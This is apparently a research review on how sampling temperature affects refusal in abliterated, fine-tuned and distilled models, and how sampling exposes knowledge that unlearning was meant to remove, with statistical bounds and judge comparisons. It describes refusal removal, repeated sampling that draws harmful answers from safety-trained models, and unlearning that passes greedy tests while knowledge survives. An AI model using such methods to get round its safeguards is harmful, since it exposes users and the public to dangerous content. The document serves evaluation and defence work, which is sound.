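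For individual models, the two counts differed by 7.0 points on average. The keyword count was significantly higher in 14 models and significantly lower in 11. In an extreme case, keyword matching counted 22.3% of the Gemma-4-31B model's replies to harmful prompts as refusals, while the other judge counted 0.6%. The difference comes from the judge, since decoding was the same for both counts.

Keyword counts also rise as more text is searched, from 32.0% at 100 tokens to 36.0% at 256 and 39.9% over the full reply. Most of the extra matches seem to be warnings containing words such as "illegal" or "harmful" in replies that WildGuard labelled as answers.

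No person checked the labels, so the study can't establish which count is more accurate. Young reports that WildGuard agreed with human labels better than keyword matching did in an earlier evaluation (kappa of 0.61 versus 0.37), but that evaluation did not cover edited models. A second language-model judge agreed closely with WildGuard on the edited models' replies (kappa of 0.82), although two judges can share the same errors.

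Sampling could make keyword lists and judges disagree more. If an edited model refuses in less standard words when sampled, as the intact Qwen2.5-7B did, a keyword list would miss some of the refusals that sampling brought back. Longer sampled replies could instead raise the count by including more warnings that match the list. A change in the keyword count between temperatures would therefore be hard to interpret without a judge that reads the replies.

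The 512-token limit cut off 65.8% of the replies scored as non-refusals. The test counted these replies as non-refusals even if the model would have refused later on.

Young's data suggest that late refusals are rare, at least under greedy decoding. When WildGuard read only the first 256 tokens of every reply, it labelled 32.1% as refusals, 0.6 points more than when it read the full replies. Of about 40,800 replies from the edited models, reading past token 256 changed the label to refusal for 131 and from refusal to non-refusal for 385. The check doesn't cover text beyond token 512 or sampled replies, where each additional token is another chance for the reply to switch between complying and refusing.

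The cut-off also makes it harder to tell how much help the model gave. A separate classifier labelled 75.1% of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful, while WildGuard labelled 55.8%. The rest may include evasive or useless answers, and some that would have become harmful after the cut-off.

### Smaller tests of edited models

An earlier comparison measured refusal rates using only keywords. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, sent 100 harmful prompts to eight edited models and counted between 2 and 54 refusals for each. Each count came from a single editing run. In a separate check on 900 replies, the keyword list classified 72.2% as non-refusals, compared with 95.7% for a trained classifier. Most of the disagreement came from replies that included a disclaimer but still answered.

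In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested ten models before and after editing, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. To choose a judge, they had two people label the replies to ten of these prompts from all 20 systems. The two people agreed on 195 of 200 labels. ChatGPT-5 matched the human results best, with a correlation of about 0.98, so they used it as the main judge for all 100 prompts. The correlation compares refusal counts for each model, so a judge that made opposite mistakes on two prompts could still score well.

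| Study | Harmful prompts per model | Main judge | 95% sampling error at a 50% refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, 2026 | 972 | WildGuard | ±3 points |
| Young, 2025 | 100 | Keyword list | ±10 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | 50 | ChatGPT-5 | ±14 points |

The sampling errors in the table account only for the choice of prompts, not for the editing run or the decoding setting, so results can differ by more than these errors. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model refused as often after editing as before, while Young (2025) counted 25 refusals in 100 from an edited Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different edits, prompts and judges, so the difference can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

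A model with no measured refusals on one test can also refuse often on another. The publisher of an edited Qwen3.8-27B reported no refusals on the 100 prompts used during editing. When Young ran the same model on the 972 test prompts, WildGuard labelled 26.4% of the replies as refusals. At that rate, the chance of no refusals on the original 100 prompts would have been less than one in a trillion. The difference must come mainly from the prompts and the scoring, and possibly from how each evaluator ran the model.

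### The missing temperature test

Few abliteration papers come close to testing refusal under sampling. The closest, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), compared original and edited Gemma and Qwen models on market forecasts. Given the same evidence, the edited models bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often. Their positions were as consistent across repeated samples as those of the originals. The task produced no refusals, so this consistency doesn't show whether an edited model would keep answering harmful prompts.

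The study also found two technical errors that had produced convincing but false effects. One was a mismatch in how the software compressed the models' weights, and the other was an outdated chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A test of how temperature affects refusal would have to use the same compression and chat template at every temperature.

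A brief search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that measured the same refusal-removed model's refusals at several sampling temperatures. Young lists a check with sampled decoding as future work. The return of refusal under sampling is therefore still a prediction for these models, based on the two-outcome model and on the refusals that sampling added in the intact Qwen2.5-7B.

Edited models that rarely refuse under greedy decoding would provide the clearest test of sampling's effect. If a model refuses 0.6% of prompts under greedy decoding, its refusal rate can hardly fall, so any sizeable change at T = 1.0 would have to be an increase. If it refuses 74.3%, the rate could move either way, and the net change could be small even if many prompts switched in each direction.

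## Refusal lost through fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. Researchers have compared greedy decoding with sampling in fine-tuned models, but not in edited ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on everyday instructions and tested them at T = 0 and T = 0.7. At the higher temperature, the Llama-based models answered slightly more harmful requests on average, while the Mistral-based models showed no visible change. The difference between temperatures was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same training.

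### Five training runs at two temperatures

Fraser and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Their paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained releases, which leaves some doubt about how much refusal training the original models had. They trained each model separately on Dolly and Alpaca, two general sets of instructions and answers with 14,624 pairs each and no safety-related questions. They repeated each training five times with different random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data (epochs), which gave 100 fine-tuned models.

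Each model then answered the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, once with greedy decoding and once at T = 0.7 with min-p at 0.1. A Mistral model that the benchmark's developers had trained for the task judged whether each reply fulfilled the request, running at temperature zero. In the developers' tests, its judgements had agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.81). The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the judge counted as fulfilled.

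Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models and both datasets. New content seems to have mattered more than the training process itself, because the score rose far less when Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions. GPT-4o-mini instead fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures.

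The researchers also tested some models five times at T = 0.7 without retraining them. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals'. This would happen if fine-tuning had made refusal of some requests uncertain rather than nearly certain, so that the outcome could change from sample to sample. When asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one reply and wrote a xenophobic attack in another.

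### Temperature compared with training seeds

Harmfulness scores varied most between training seeds in Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 at T = 0.7, a difference of about 40 requests. The paper gives only this range in numbers and shows the rest in charts.

Sampling noise probably explains only part of the gap. If the five models had been identical and their replies independent, each score would have had a standard deviation of at most 2.0 percentage points. The highest and lowest of five such scores would differ by about 4.6 points on average, half the observed gap. The observed gap is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so chance may have widened it.

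For the Llama-based models, the average score over the five seeds was always higher at T = 0.7 than at T = 0. Fraser and colleagues call the increase small but consistent. The ranges at the two temperatures overlapped heavily, so the average effect of temperature was smaller than the typical gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring training runs. The five epochs of a run are successive versions of one model, so the consistency is weaker evidence than it looks.

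The overlap alone doesn't justify Fraser and colleagues' inference that someone who had trained only one model might have reached a different conclusion about temperature. Suppose five models score 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 78% under greedy decoding, and each scores two points higher when sampled. The ranges, 70–78% and 72–80%, mostly overlap, yet sampling raised every score. Someone with only one of these models would compare its two scores and find the same two-point increase, because differences between training runs would cancel out.

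Sampling noise would not cancel. If the true rise is two points and the standard deviation is also two points, a single sampled run would show a fall about one time in six. An evaluator could avoid this by sampling the same model several times. Training seeds are a bigger problem when an evaluator compares different models, such as one trained with a protective method and one trained without it.

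### Why sampling produced more answers

The Llama result goes against the prediction that sampling might bring back some refusals in edited models. If a fine-tuned model answers 75% of harmful requests under greedy decoding, it gives three times as many answers as refusals, so sampling raises the number of answers only if a refusal is more than three times as likely to change as an answer. In the intact Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2.0, greedy refusals were only about half as likely to change as greedy answers.

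The few refusals left after fine-tuning may have been fragile. They may also have relied on one stock opening phrase while answers began in many ways, in which case a higher temperature would make answers more likely.

Min-p may also have hidden refusals. In the two-outcome model, a refusal with a 15% chance at T = 1 has only about an 8% chance at T = 0.7, against 92% for the answer. If the decoder applies temperature first, min-p at 0.1 would discard this refusal because it has less than a tenth of the answer's probability. In that order, min-p discards any refusal with less than about a 17% chance at T = 1. If the decoder truncates first, the cut-off is about 9%. The model could then give a refusal below the cut-off only through later tokens in the reply.

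Some of the extra answers may not have been useful. When asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model wrote a vague sentence about the economy being a disaster. The judge counted this as fulfilling the request, although a tool that measures offensive language rated it almost harmless. If sampling produced more replies like this, the score would rise without the model giving more help.

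*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with three of the same researchers, found that the choice of judge can reverse a trend. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca and scored its replies with two judges. From the first epoch to the fifth, the SORRY-Bench judge often counted more fulfilled requests, while Llama Guard, a classifier of harmful content, counted fewer harmful replies. Results also depended on the requests used. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics became less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on another set of requests. A small temperature effect measured with one judge and one benchmark may not carry over to others.

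### Declining to guess in distilled models

The average refusal rate can stay the same while the refused prompts change, so some studies compare models prompt by prompt. These comparisons need to account for how many refusals would have disappeared if the original model had answered the same prompts again. Rath (2026) measured this in *What the Abstention Option Measures* for models made by distillation, in which a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher.

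Rath used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions describe people without giving enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is "unknown". In this study, a refusal means choosing that option instead of guessing, not turning down a harmful request. The harmful choice is the person whom a stereotype would suggest.

Each model answered 12,148 ambiguous questions five times at T = 0.3, with a different sampling seed each time. Each question therefore has a refusal rate between 0% and 100%, in steps of 20 percentage points. The repeated runs also allow a comparison between two runs of the same unmodified model. Rath calls the changes between such runs sampling churn.

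### Lost refusals without any change in the model

Suppose we ask an original model 1,000 questions. It always declines 700, never declines 100, and has a 50% chance of declining each of the other 200. The table shows what to expect from two independent runs.

| Questions | Chance of declining | Declined in the first run | Declined in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 100% | 700 | 700 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
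| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | | 800 | 750 |

In the second run, the model answers 50 of the 800 questions that it declined in the first. It also declines 50 that it had answered, so the total number of refusals stays at 800. An evaluator who looked only at the original refusals would report a loss of 6.25%, although the model's probability of refusing any given question has not changed.

Now suppose training makes the model always answer 40 of the 700 questions it used to decline every time, and changes nothing else. The evaluator compares one run from before training with one from after and finds 90 lost refusals, or 11.25%. Subtracting the 6.25% from the untouched model leaves 5%, which corresponds to the 40 questions that training changed.

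The baseline works because, like the test, it starts from questions that the original model declined, so chance can only remove refusals in both. Howard and colleagues' experiment had no such baseline for the share of refusals preserved at high temperature, since it started from a single greedy reply.

Subtracting the baseline can still mislead if training also changes how the model responds to the uncertain questions. Suppose the trained model answers the same 40 questions but now always declines the 200 uncertain ones. The evaluator would find only 40 lost refusals, or 5%. This is below the baseline from an ordinary rerun, even though the model has lost 40 firm refusals.

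Rath tested which measures can detect such changes by altering the recorded answers of one unmodified model, SmolLM2-1.7B. When 5% of its refusals became stereotyped answers, the overall refusal rate detected the change in 87% of simulated tests. When the same number of refusals moved to other questions without changing the totals, the overall rate detected the change in only 10% of tests. A question-by-question count detected the two changes in 98% and 95% of tests, respectively, but it also responds to churn, so it needs the baseline.

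### Reliable and unreliable refusals

Split-half reliability measures how well a model's pattern of refusals repeats across runs. Rath divided the five runs into a group of two and a group of three and calculated each question's refusal rate in each group. The reliability is the rank correlation between the two sets of rates, averaged over all ten possible divisions. A value of 1 means the questions rank in the same order by refusal rate in both groups, and 0 means one group's ranking gives no information about the other's.

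| Untouched model | Answers that declined | Questions never declined | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.6% | 23% | 0.99 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83.2% | 16% | 0.99 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5.4% | 90% | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19.2% | 56% | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 32.1% | 27% | 0.37 |

The first two columns of figures explain most of the differences. Gemma never declined 23% of the questions, so all its refusals came from the other 77%. Since 76.6% of all its answers were refusals, it must have declined those questions about 99% of the time. Phi's figures give almost the same result. Both models decline one group of questions and answer the rest, and the groups are the same in nearly every run.

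SmolLM2-360M declined 73% of the questions at least once, but on average it declined those in only 44% of runs. Its overall refusal rate of 32.1% is close to the one third expected from choosing randomly among three options, so many of its apparent refusals may be random guesses of "unknown". OLMo-2-1B also declined in about 44% of runs on the questions it declined at least once.

A correlation between groups of two and three runs understates the reliability of all five together. Rath corrected for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, where ρ is the split-half value:

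corrected reliability = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

For SmolLM2-360M, this raises the correlation between reruns from 0.37 to 0.54. A trained version whose refusal rates correlated at 0.5 with the original's would therefore match the original almost as well as a rerun would. For a version of Gemma, the same 0.5 would mean a large change, because Gemma's reruns correlate at up to 0.99.

Reliability also depends on temperature. These answers are mostly single letters, so the odds rule from the two-outcome model should hold closely for any pair of options. If the odds of a model choosing "unknown" over one person are four to one at T = 1, they are about 100 to one at T = 0.3. A test at T = 1 would probably find more churn and lower reliability in the same models, so a baseline measured at one temperature can't be used at another.

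### Distillation compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Rath also fine-tuned each student on the same prompts with the dataset's own answers instead of the teacher's, to find out what distillation adds. The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that became stereotyped answers. The churn floor is the same share measured between reruns of the untouched model, and the last two columns show how far the trained models were above or below it. Ranges cover three training seeds, except for Phi, which had one run of each kind.

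| Student | Churn floor | Fine-tuned, points above floor | Distilled, points above floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

The evidence for real loss is clearest in Gemma. Churn explains almost none of its lost refusals, and the distilled version lost 1.6 to 2.8 points more than the fine-tuned one across all training seeds. These figures cover only stereotyped answers. When answers that chose either person are counted, the distilled versions lost 9.8% to 14.9% of the original's refusals and the fine-tuned versions lost 6.1% to 10.4%.

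The distilled versions of SmolLM2-1.7B show no clear loss of refusal beyond churn, the change seen when the same model answers the same prompts again. They gave stereotyped answers to 12.0% to 15.9% of the prompts the original had refused, but the original did so for 14.5% when it answered again. Without that comparison, the distilled versions would have appeared to lose more refusals than any version of Gemma.

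The values for fine-tuning may be negative because the fine-tuned models decline more often overall or because they keep the original's particular refusals. The fine-tuned SmolLM2 models declined 15% to 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for the original, and a model that declines more often loses fewer of the original's refusals by chance alone. Rath adjusted for this by dividing the loss by how often each model gave stereotyped answers overall. The adjusted loss for the fine-tuned models was still only 0.6 to 0.9 times that for reruns of the original, so they kept somewhat more of the original's particular refusals than a rerun would. The distilled models lost about as much as a rerun, at 0.9 to 1.1 times its adjusted loss.

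OLMo's losses were well above its floor, but its refusals were too unstable to allow a comparison of fine-tuning and distillation. The distilled models did worse than the fine-tuned ones at some seeds but not others.

The percentages themselves shouldn't be applied to harmful requests, or even to free-text answers about stereotypes. When Rath removed the answer options from the SmolLM2 test, questions that had lost a multiple-choice refusal were no more likely than others to get a stereotyped answer. Those questions accounted for only 2% to 3% of the stereotyped answers.

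An evaluator who claims that an edit or a round of training removed particular refusals can rerun the original model on the same harmful requests with the same decoding settings. The share of its refusals that change between runs is the baseline. With greedy decoding, the baseline would be small but perhaps not zero, since some labels changed between greedy runs in Larsen's study.

### Repeating the training as well as the sampling

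The baseline doesn't cover variation between training runs, which matters here as it did for Young's edits. Rath compared SmolLM2-1.7B models fine-tuned identically except for the seed, and found that 1.7% to 22.9% of the prompts one model refused got stereotyped answers from another. For distillation, the range was 4.3% to 20.3%. The same trained models had lost 7.9% to 15.9% of the original model's refusals, so changing the seed could matter as much as the training itself.

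Training seeds have also changed how well safeguards appear to work. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two methods meant to keep a model safe after someone fine-tunes it on harmful material. The original evaluation of one method had used a fixed order of training examples and greedy decoding, so nothing in it was random. Qi and colleagues kept greedy decoding but shuffled the examples and repeated the test with five seeds. The published scores lay within the range of their results, but in some conditions the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard.

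The at-least-one-of-K formula applies to training runs as it does to replies. If a safeguard fails in a third of training runs, it will probably hold in any single run, but the chance of at least one failure in five independent runs is 87%.

The study doesn't show how much decoding contributed. Qi and colleagues also ran tests with sampled replies, but they changed the training software at the same time, so either change could have caused any difference. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to test the same trained models with and without sampling, as Fraser and colleagues did.

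## Unlearning that passes a greedy test and fails under sampling

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted text or facts that would help someone build a weapon, without retraining it from scratch. As with abliteration, the result is a claim of removal, which researchers have mostly tested on one greedy answer per question. Sampling produces many correct answers that greedy decoding misses. Some are lucky guesses, so a correct answer that is hard to guess is better evidence that the knowledge survived.

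Unlearning methods use a forget set of material the model should lose and usually a retain set of material it should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common method, trains the model to give the forget set's text a lower probability than the original model did. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set's topic. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes another family of methods, which overlaps with refusal because it trains the model to refuse questions about the topic.

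Three unlearning benchmarks are widely used. TOFU covers 200 invented authors, MUSE-News covers BBC news stories, and WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, point out that TOFU and MUSE-News mostly concern the effect of particular training texts, while WMDP concerns a whole capability. For TOFU and MUSE-News, researchers can build a reference model by retraining without the forget set.

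### An upper bound on the chance of a leak

Most deployed models sample their replies, so Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed testing the distribution of answers instead of a single answer. They ask the model the same question n times, score each answer from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak), and use the scores to calculate an upper bound on how likely the next answer is to leak.

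In the simplest case, every score is 0 or 1, and each answer leaks with some unknown probability p. Suppose that 100 sampled answers contain no leak. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^100, which shrinks as p grows. Setting it to 1% gives the largest p that the evaluator can't yet rule out:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.01^(1/100) ≈ 0.045

If the model leaked more than 4.5% of the time, a clean run of 100 would occur less than once in 100 attempts. The evaluator can therefore say with 99% confidence that p is at most 4.5%. When some answers do leak, the evaluator looks for the p at which the chance of seeing that many leaks or fewer is 1%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. For S leaks in n answers and an error rate α, Scholten and colleagues write it as

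M_bin = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B is the value below which a share 1 − α of a beta distribution lies, and the last two numbers set the shape of that distribution. The table gives some values for α = 1%.

| Sampled answers | Leaks | Upper bound on leak probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0.45% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.65% |

A single clean sample rules out almost nothing. The researchers normally drew 1,024.

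For graded scores, the upper bound on the chance that an answer scores above a threshold x is the share of sampled answers above x plus a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n), which is 4.7 percentage points for 1,024 answers. This bound holds for every threshold at once, but it can never fall below the margin, so it is about ten times looser than the yes-or-no bound after a clean run. Two further metrics bound the average score and its standard deviation. The suggested metric for quick checks during development is the average plus twice the standard deviation, which carries no guarantee.

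Each bound covers one prompt under one decoding setting, so a very low bound for one wording does not rule out another wording that leaks every time. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) planted invented 16-character secrets in two Qwen3 models, trained the models to withhold them, and ran 4,096 prompts for each of 48 combinations of secret and model version. With greedy decoding, 30 of the 48 combinations leaked on at least one prompt. An evaluator who picked 256 of the prompts at random would miss every leak in 41% of those 30 cases, on average.

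### Leaks in models that had passed

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have lost the information. Under sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 or more of the 1,024 sampled answers to a question leak.

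On TOFU, they found unlearned models that had the same greedy score on a question but whose scores spread very differently across 1,024 sampled answers. For two methods based on gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the forget set, the average sampled score matched the greedy score, although individual answers varied considerably. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes plain sampling among its methods for recovering unlearned knowledge.

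### The same test on harmful requests

The part of the study closest to refusal used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Scholten and colleagues sampled answers from Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and used a classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to be toxic. For the one request per model that they show in detail, the average score of 1,024 sampled answers was higher than the score of the greedy answer. Over the full set, the models generally looked robust under greedy decoding, but the researchers concluded from the upper bounds that none of them was.

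This is good evidence that a harmless greedy answer doesn't guarantee harmless samples. It is weaker evidence that sampling raises average harm, because when the greedy answer scores close to zero, the sampled average can't be much lower. Howard and colleagues' test had the same limitation. The bound is also designed to lie above the observed rate, and would be 0.45% even if none of a request's 1,024 answers were toxic.

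The classifier measured toxicity, so a rambling but harmless reply would look as safe as a refusal. The study's appendix gives a top-p of 0.9 but no temperature, which makes the result hard to compare with the other tests of refusal. Truncation may also have hidden some harmful answers.

### Leakage over repeated answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, objected that this approach measures leaks one answer at a time, while a determined user can keep asking. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

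leak@k = E[max(S_1, ..., S_k)]

where S_j is the score of answer j. With yes-or-no scores, this is the at-least-one-of-K rate. The two approaches are therefore closer than the objection implies, because a bound on p also gives a bound on leak@k. After a clean run of 1,024 answers, p could still be as high as 0.45%, which would mean a 44% chance of at least one leak in the next 128.

To estimate leak@k, they sample n = 200 answers per question and count the number of leaks, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain at least one leak:

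1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of the 200 answers leak, the chance that a random group of 64 contains neither is (136/200) × (135/199), or about 46%, so the estimate of leak@64 is 54%. Simply putting 2/200 into the at-least-one-of-K formula gives 47%, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. For graded scores, they repeat the calculation at every score threshold and average the results.

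The TOFU test covered 400 questions about 20 authors that a small Llama 3.2 model was supposed to forget. A language model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. The researchers avoided scoring by word overlap, which gave 0.8 out of 1 to an answer that named an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction. Because Scholten and colleagues used word overlap on TOFU, part of the spread they found may reflect differences in wording rather than knowledge.

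The table shows the share of questions answered correctly under greedy decoding and the share answered correctly at least once in k samples at T = 1.0 without truncation. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
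| Retrained without the forget set | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 25.2% | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |

The NPO model's average leak rate hardly changed between greedy decoding and one sample, but its answers to individual questions changed in both directions. On the 81% of questions where its greedy answer was safe, 10.7% of sampled answers leaked. On the other 19%, where its greedy answer leaked, 62.4% of sampled answers did. The refusals of the intact Qwen2.5-7B also changed in both directions.

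The leak rate grows with k roughly as 1 − (1 − L_1) · k^(−γ), where L_1 is the leak rate for one answer. Feng and colleagues' forecast for repeated attacks has the same form. For NPO, γ is 0.223, so each time k doubles, about 14% of the questions that had not yet leaked do so.

Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost level as k grew at T = 1.0 with top-p at 0.2, but it rose clearly at T = 0.2 with no truncation. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 20%, so decoding is almost greedy. An evaluator who reports only "T = 1.0" may therefore have run a nearly greedy test.

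### Correct answers from a model that never knew

The retrained model's training data left out the forgotten authors, yet it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. Many of those answers must have been guesses, because TOFU's questions cover things such as an author's genre, which have a limited number of plausible answers. BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below the retrained model's rate, so it doesn't prove that knowledge survived. NPO's rate is 12 points above the retrained model's, and GradDiff's is close to the original model's, so the evidence that knowledge survived is stronger for those two methods.

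Sampling can also produce correct details that look hard to guess. One MUSE-News question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, a town in Poland. The retrained model, which had not been trained on the article, produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples.

Guessing matters even more in multiple-choice tests such as WMDP. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. RMU's score on WMDP rose with k, while NPO's stayed at 26% in every setting. NPO seems to have damaged the model more than it removed specific knowledge. The model's free-form answers were gibberish, and when Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that 94% of the time.

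A retrained model is therefore a better target than a leak rate of zero. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) counts an unlearned model as successful on TOFU if its leak@k matches the retrained model's. Feng and Stiller's 16-character secrets don't require this comparison, because the chance of guessing one is negligible.

A rate far below the retrained model's is also suspicious. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds any leaks to the forget set and trains again. It brought leak@128 on TOFU down to 4.1%. A model never trained on the forget set would guess correctly more often than that, so the RULE model has probably learned to avoid the correct answers rather than forgotten them. That may be enough to protect the information in practice.

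### How one sampled token can release the rest

To see how leaks begin, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 answers to a MUSE-News question about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which was £45.50. In the two answers that leaked the price, the "4" after the pound sign had an average probability of about 18%, while the final "0" had about 86%. If greedy decoding picks a different token at the start, it never reaches the later digits. Refusals similarly depend on their opening words.

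Two leaks are weak evidence, especially since many prices end in 50, but other work supports the mechanism. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a model prompted to treat an answer as unknown still tends to complete it once part of it is in the text. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), NPO reduced how often a planted text appeared in greedy output. But when the researchers supplied the text's first six tokens and scored the continuation token by token, the model's top prediction was still correct 90% to 100% of the time.

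### Deterministic output is not forgetting

Scholten and colleagues proposed a fix that makes sampled answers less varied. During unlearning, they penalise entropy on the forget set, which concentrates probability on fewer tokens. They also switch to greedy decoding when the model's average confidence in the most likely token exceeds 0.9. In their tests, this sharply reduced leakage with little effect on the model's usefulness.

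Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a model should be able to give varied answers without ever producing the forgotten information. Making it more deterministic hides the knowledge from sampling but doesn't remove it. In their TOFU test, the entropy penalty didn't even hide it. The model with the penalty leaked on 76.4% of questions in 128 tries, compared with 74.5% for plain NPO. The comparison is inconclusive because the model with the penalty already leaked more under greedy decoding, and the researchers describe adding only the penalty, not the switch to greedy decoding.

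Their objection doesn't depend on that result, because anyone who runs an open model can turn off the switch and raise the temperature, which makes a rare leaking token more likely. On a hosted service with fixed settings, users can do neither, so the fix could still protect the information.

Sampling can expose knowledge that survived unlearning, but a lack of leaks doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read answers from a model's intermediate layers. They recovered substantial parts of news articles that the models had been trained to forget, even though the models' output contained almost none of the text. They also proved that a pattern of internal activity can carry the information without affecting the final layer's output.

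### Removed knowledge and removed refusal

A single sampled answer can refute the claim that a model has lost some knowledge, because that claim is about what the model is able to produce. A single sampled refusal is weaker evidence against the claim that refusal is gone, since that claim is usually about how the model tends to respond.

One leaked answer refutes a claim of complete forgetting, unless guessing could explain it. More samples without a leak may show that leaks are rare, but the forgetting is still incomplete.

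One refusal from a refusal-removed model shows that it can still refuse under those settings, but a model that refuses once in 1,000 answers has lost nearly all of its refusal. A single refusal doesn't prove that part of the original safety training survived, because models also learn to refuse from ordinary text. A model without safety training would serve the same purpose as the retrained model in unlearning, and its refusal rate might be a fairer target than zero.

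One compliant answer from an intact model shows that the model doesn't always refuse, not that its refusal has been removed. Scholten and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe sampling as breaking both unlearned and aligned models. A single harmful answer can do as much damage as a leaked password, so it is worth looking for, but it doesn't show how often the model refuses.

The statistical bound applies unchanged to refusal. If a refusal-removed model never refuses in 1,024 independent responses sampled for a prompt, we can say with 99% confidence that its probability of refusing that prompt is at most 0.45% under the same decoding settings. Young's greedy tests can't establish such a bound.

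## Repeated requests, incoherent answers and the judge's verdict

An upper bound on the chance of refusal is only as reliable as the judge that labels the replies. A few labeling mistakes hardly change an average over single replies, but they matter much more when one verdict among many decides the result for a whole prompt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the October 2026 study that repeated plain requests, found that the share of requests Llama 2 7B Chat appeared to answer at least once depended heavily on the judge.

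### One hundred replies to each request

The 50 requests came from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and the model answered each one 100 times. The temperature of 0.8 is the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally, and the researchers set top-k to 40 and top-p to 0.9. Three automatic judges scored the replies:

- A keyword list counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases.
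- The classifier from Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiment scored one reply per request, which a separate model had picked as the most promising.
- Qwen3-30B, a general language model, followed the instructions of an evaluation method called StrongREJECT. It checked whether the reply refused, then rated how specific and how convincing it was.

StrongREJECT combines these ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

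score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the two ratings, each from 1 to 5. A reply counts as a success only if its score is above 0.5, so a reply rated 3 on both just misses.

| Judge | One reply per request | At least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
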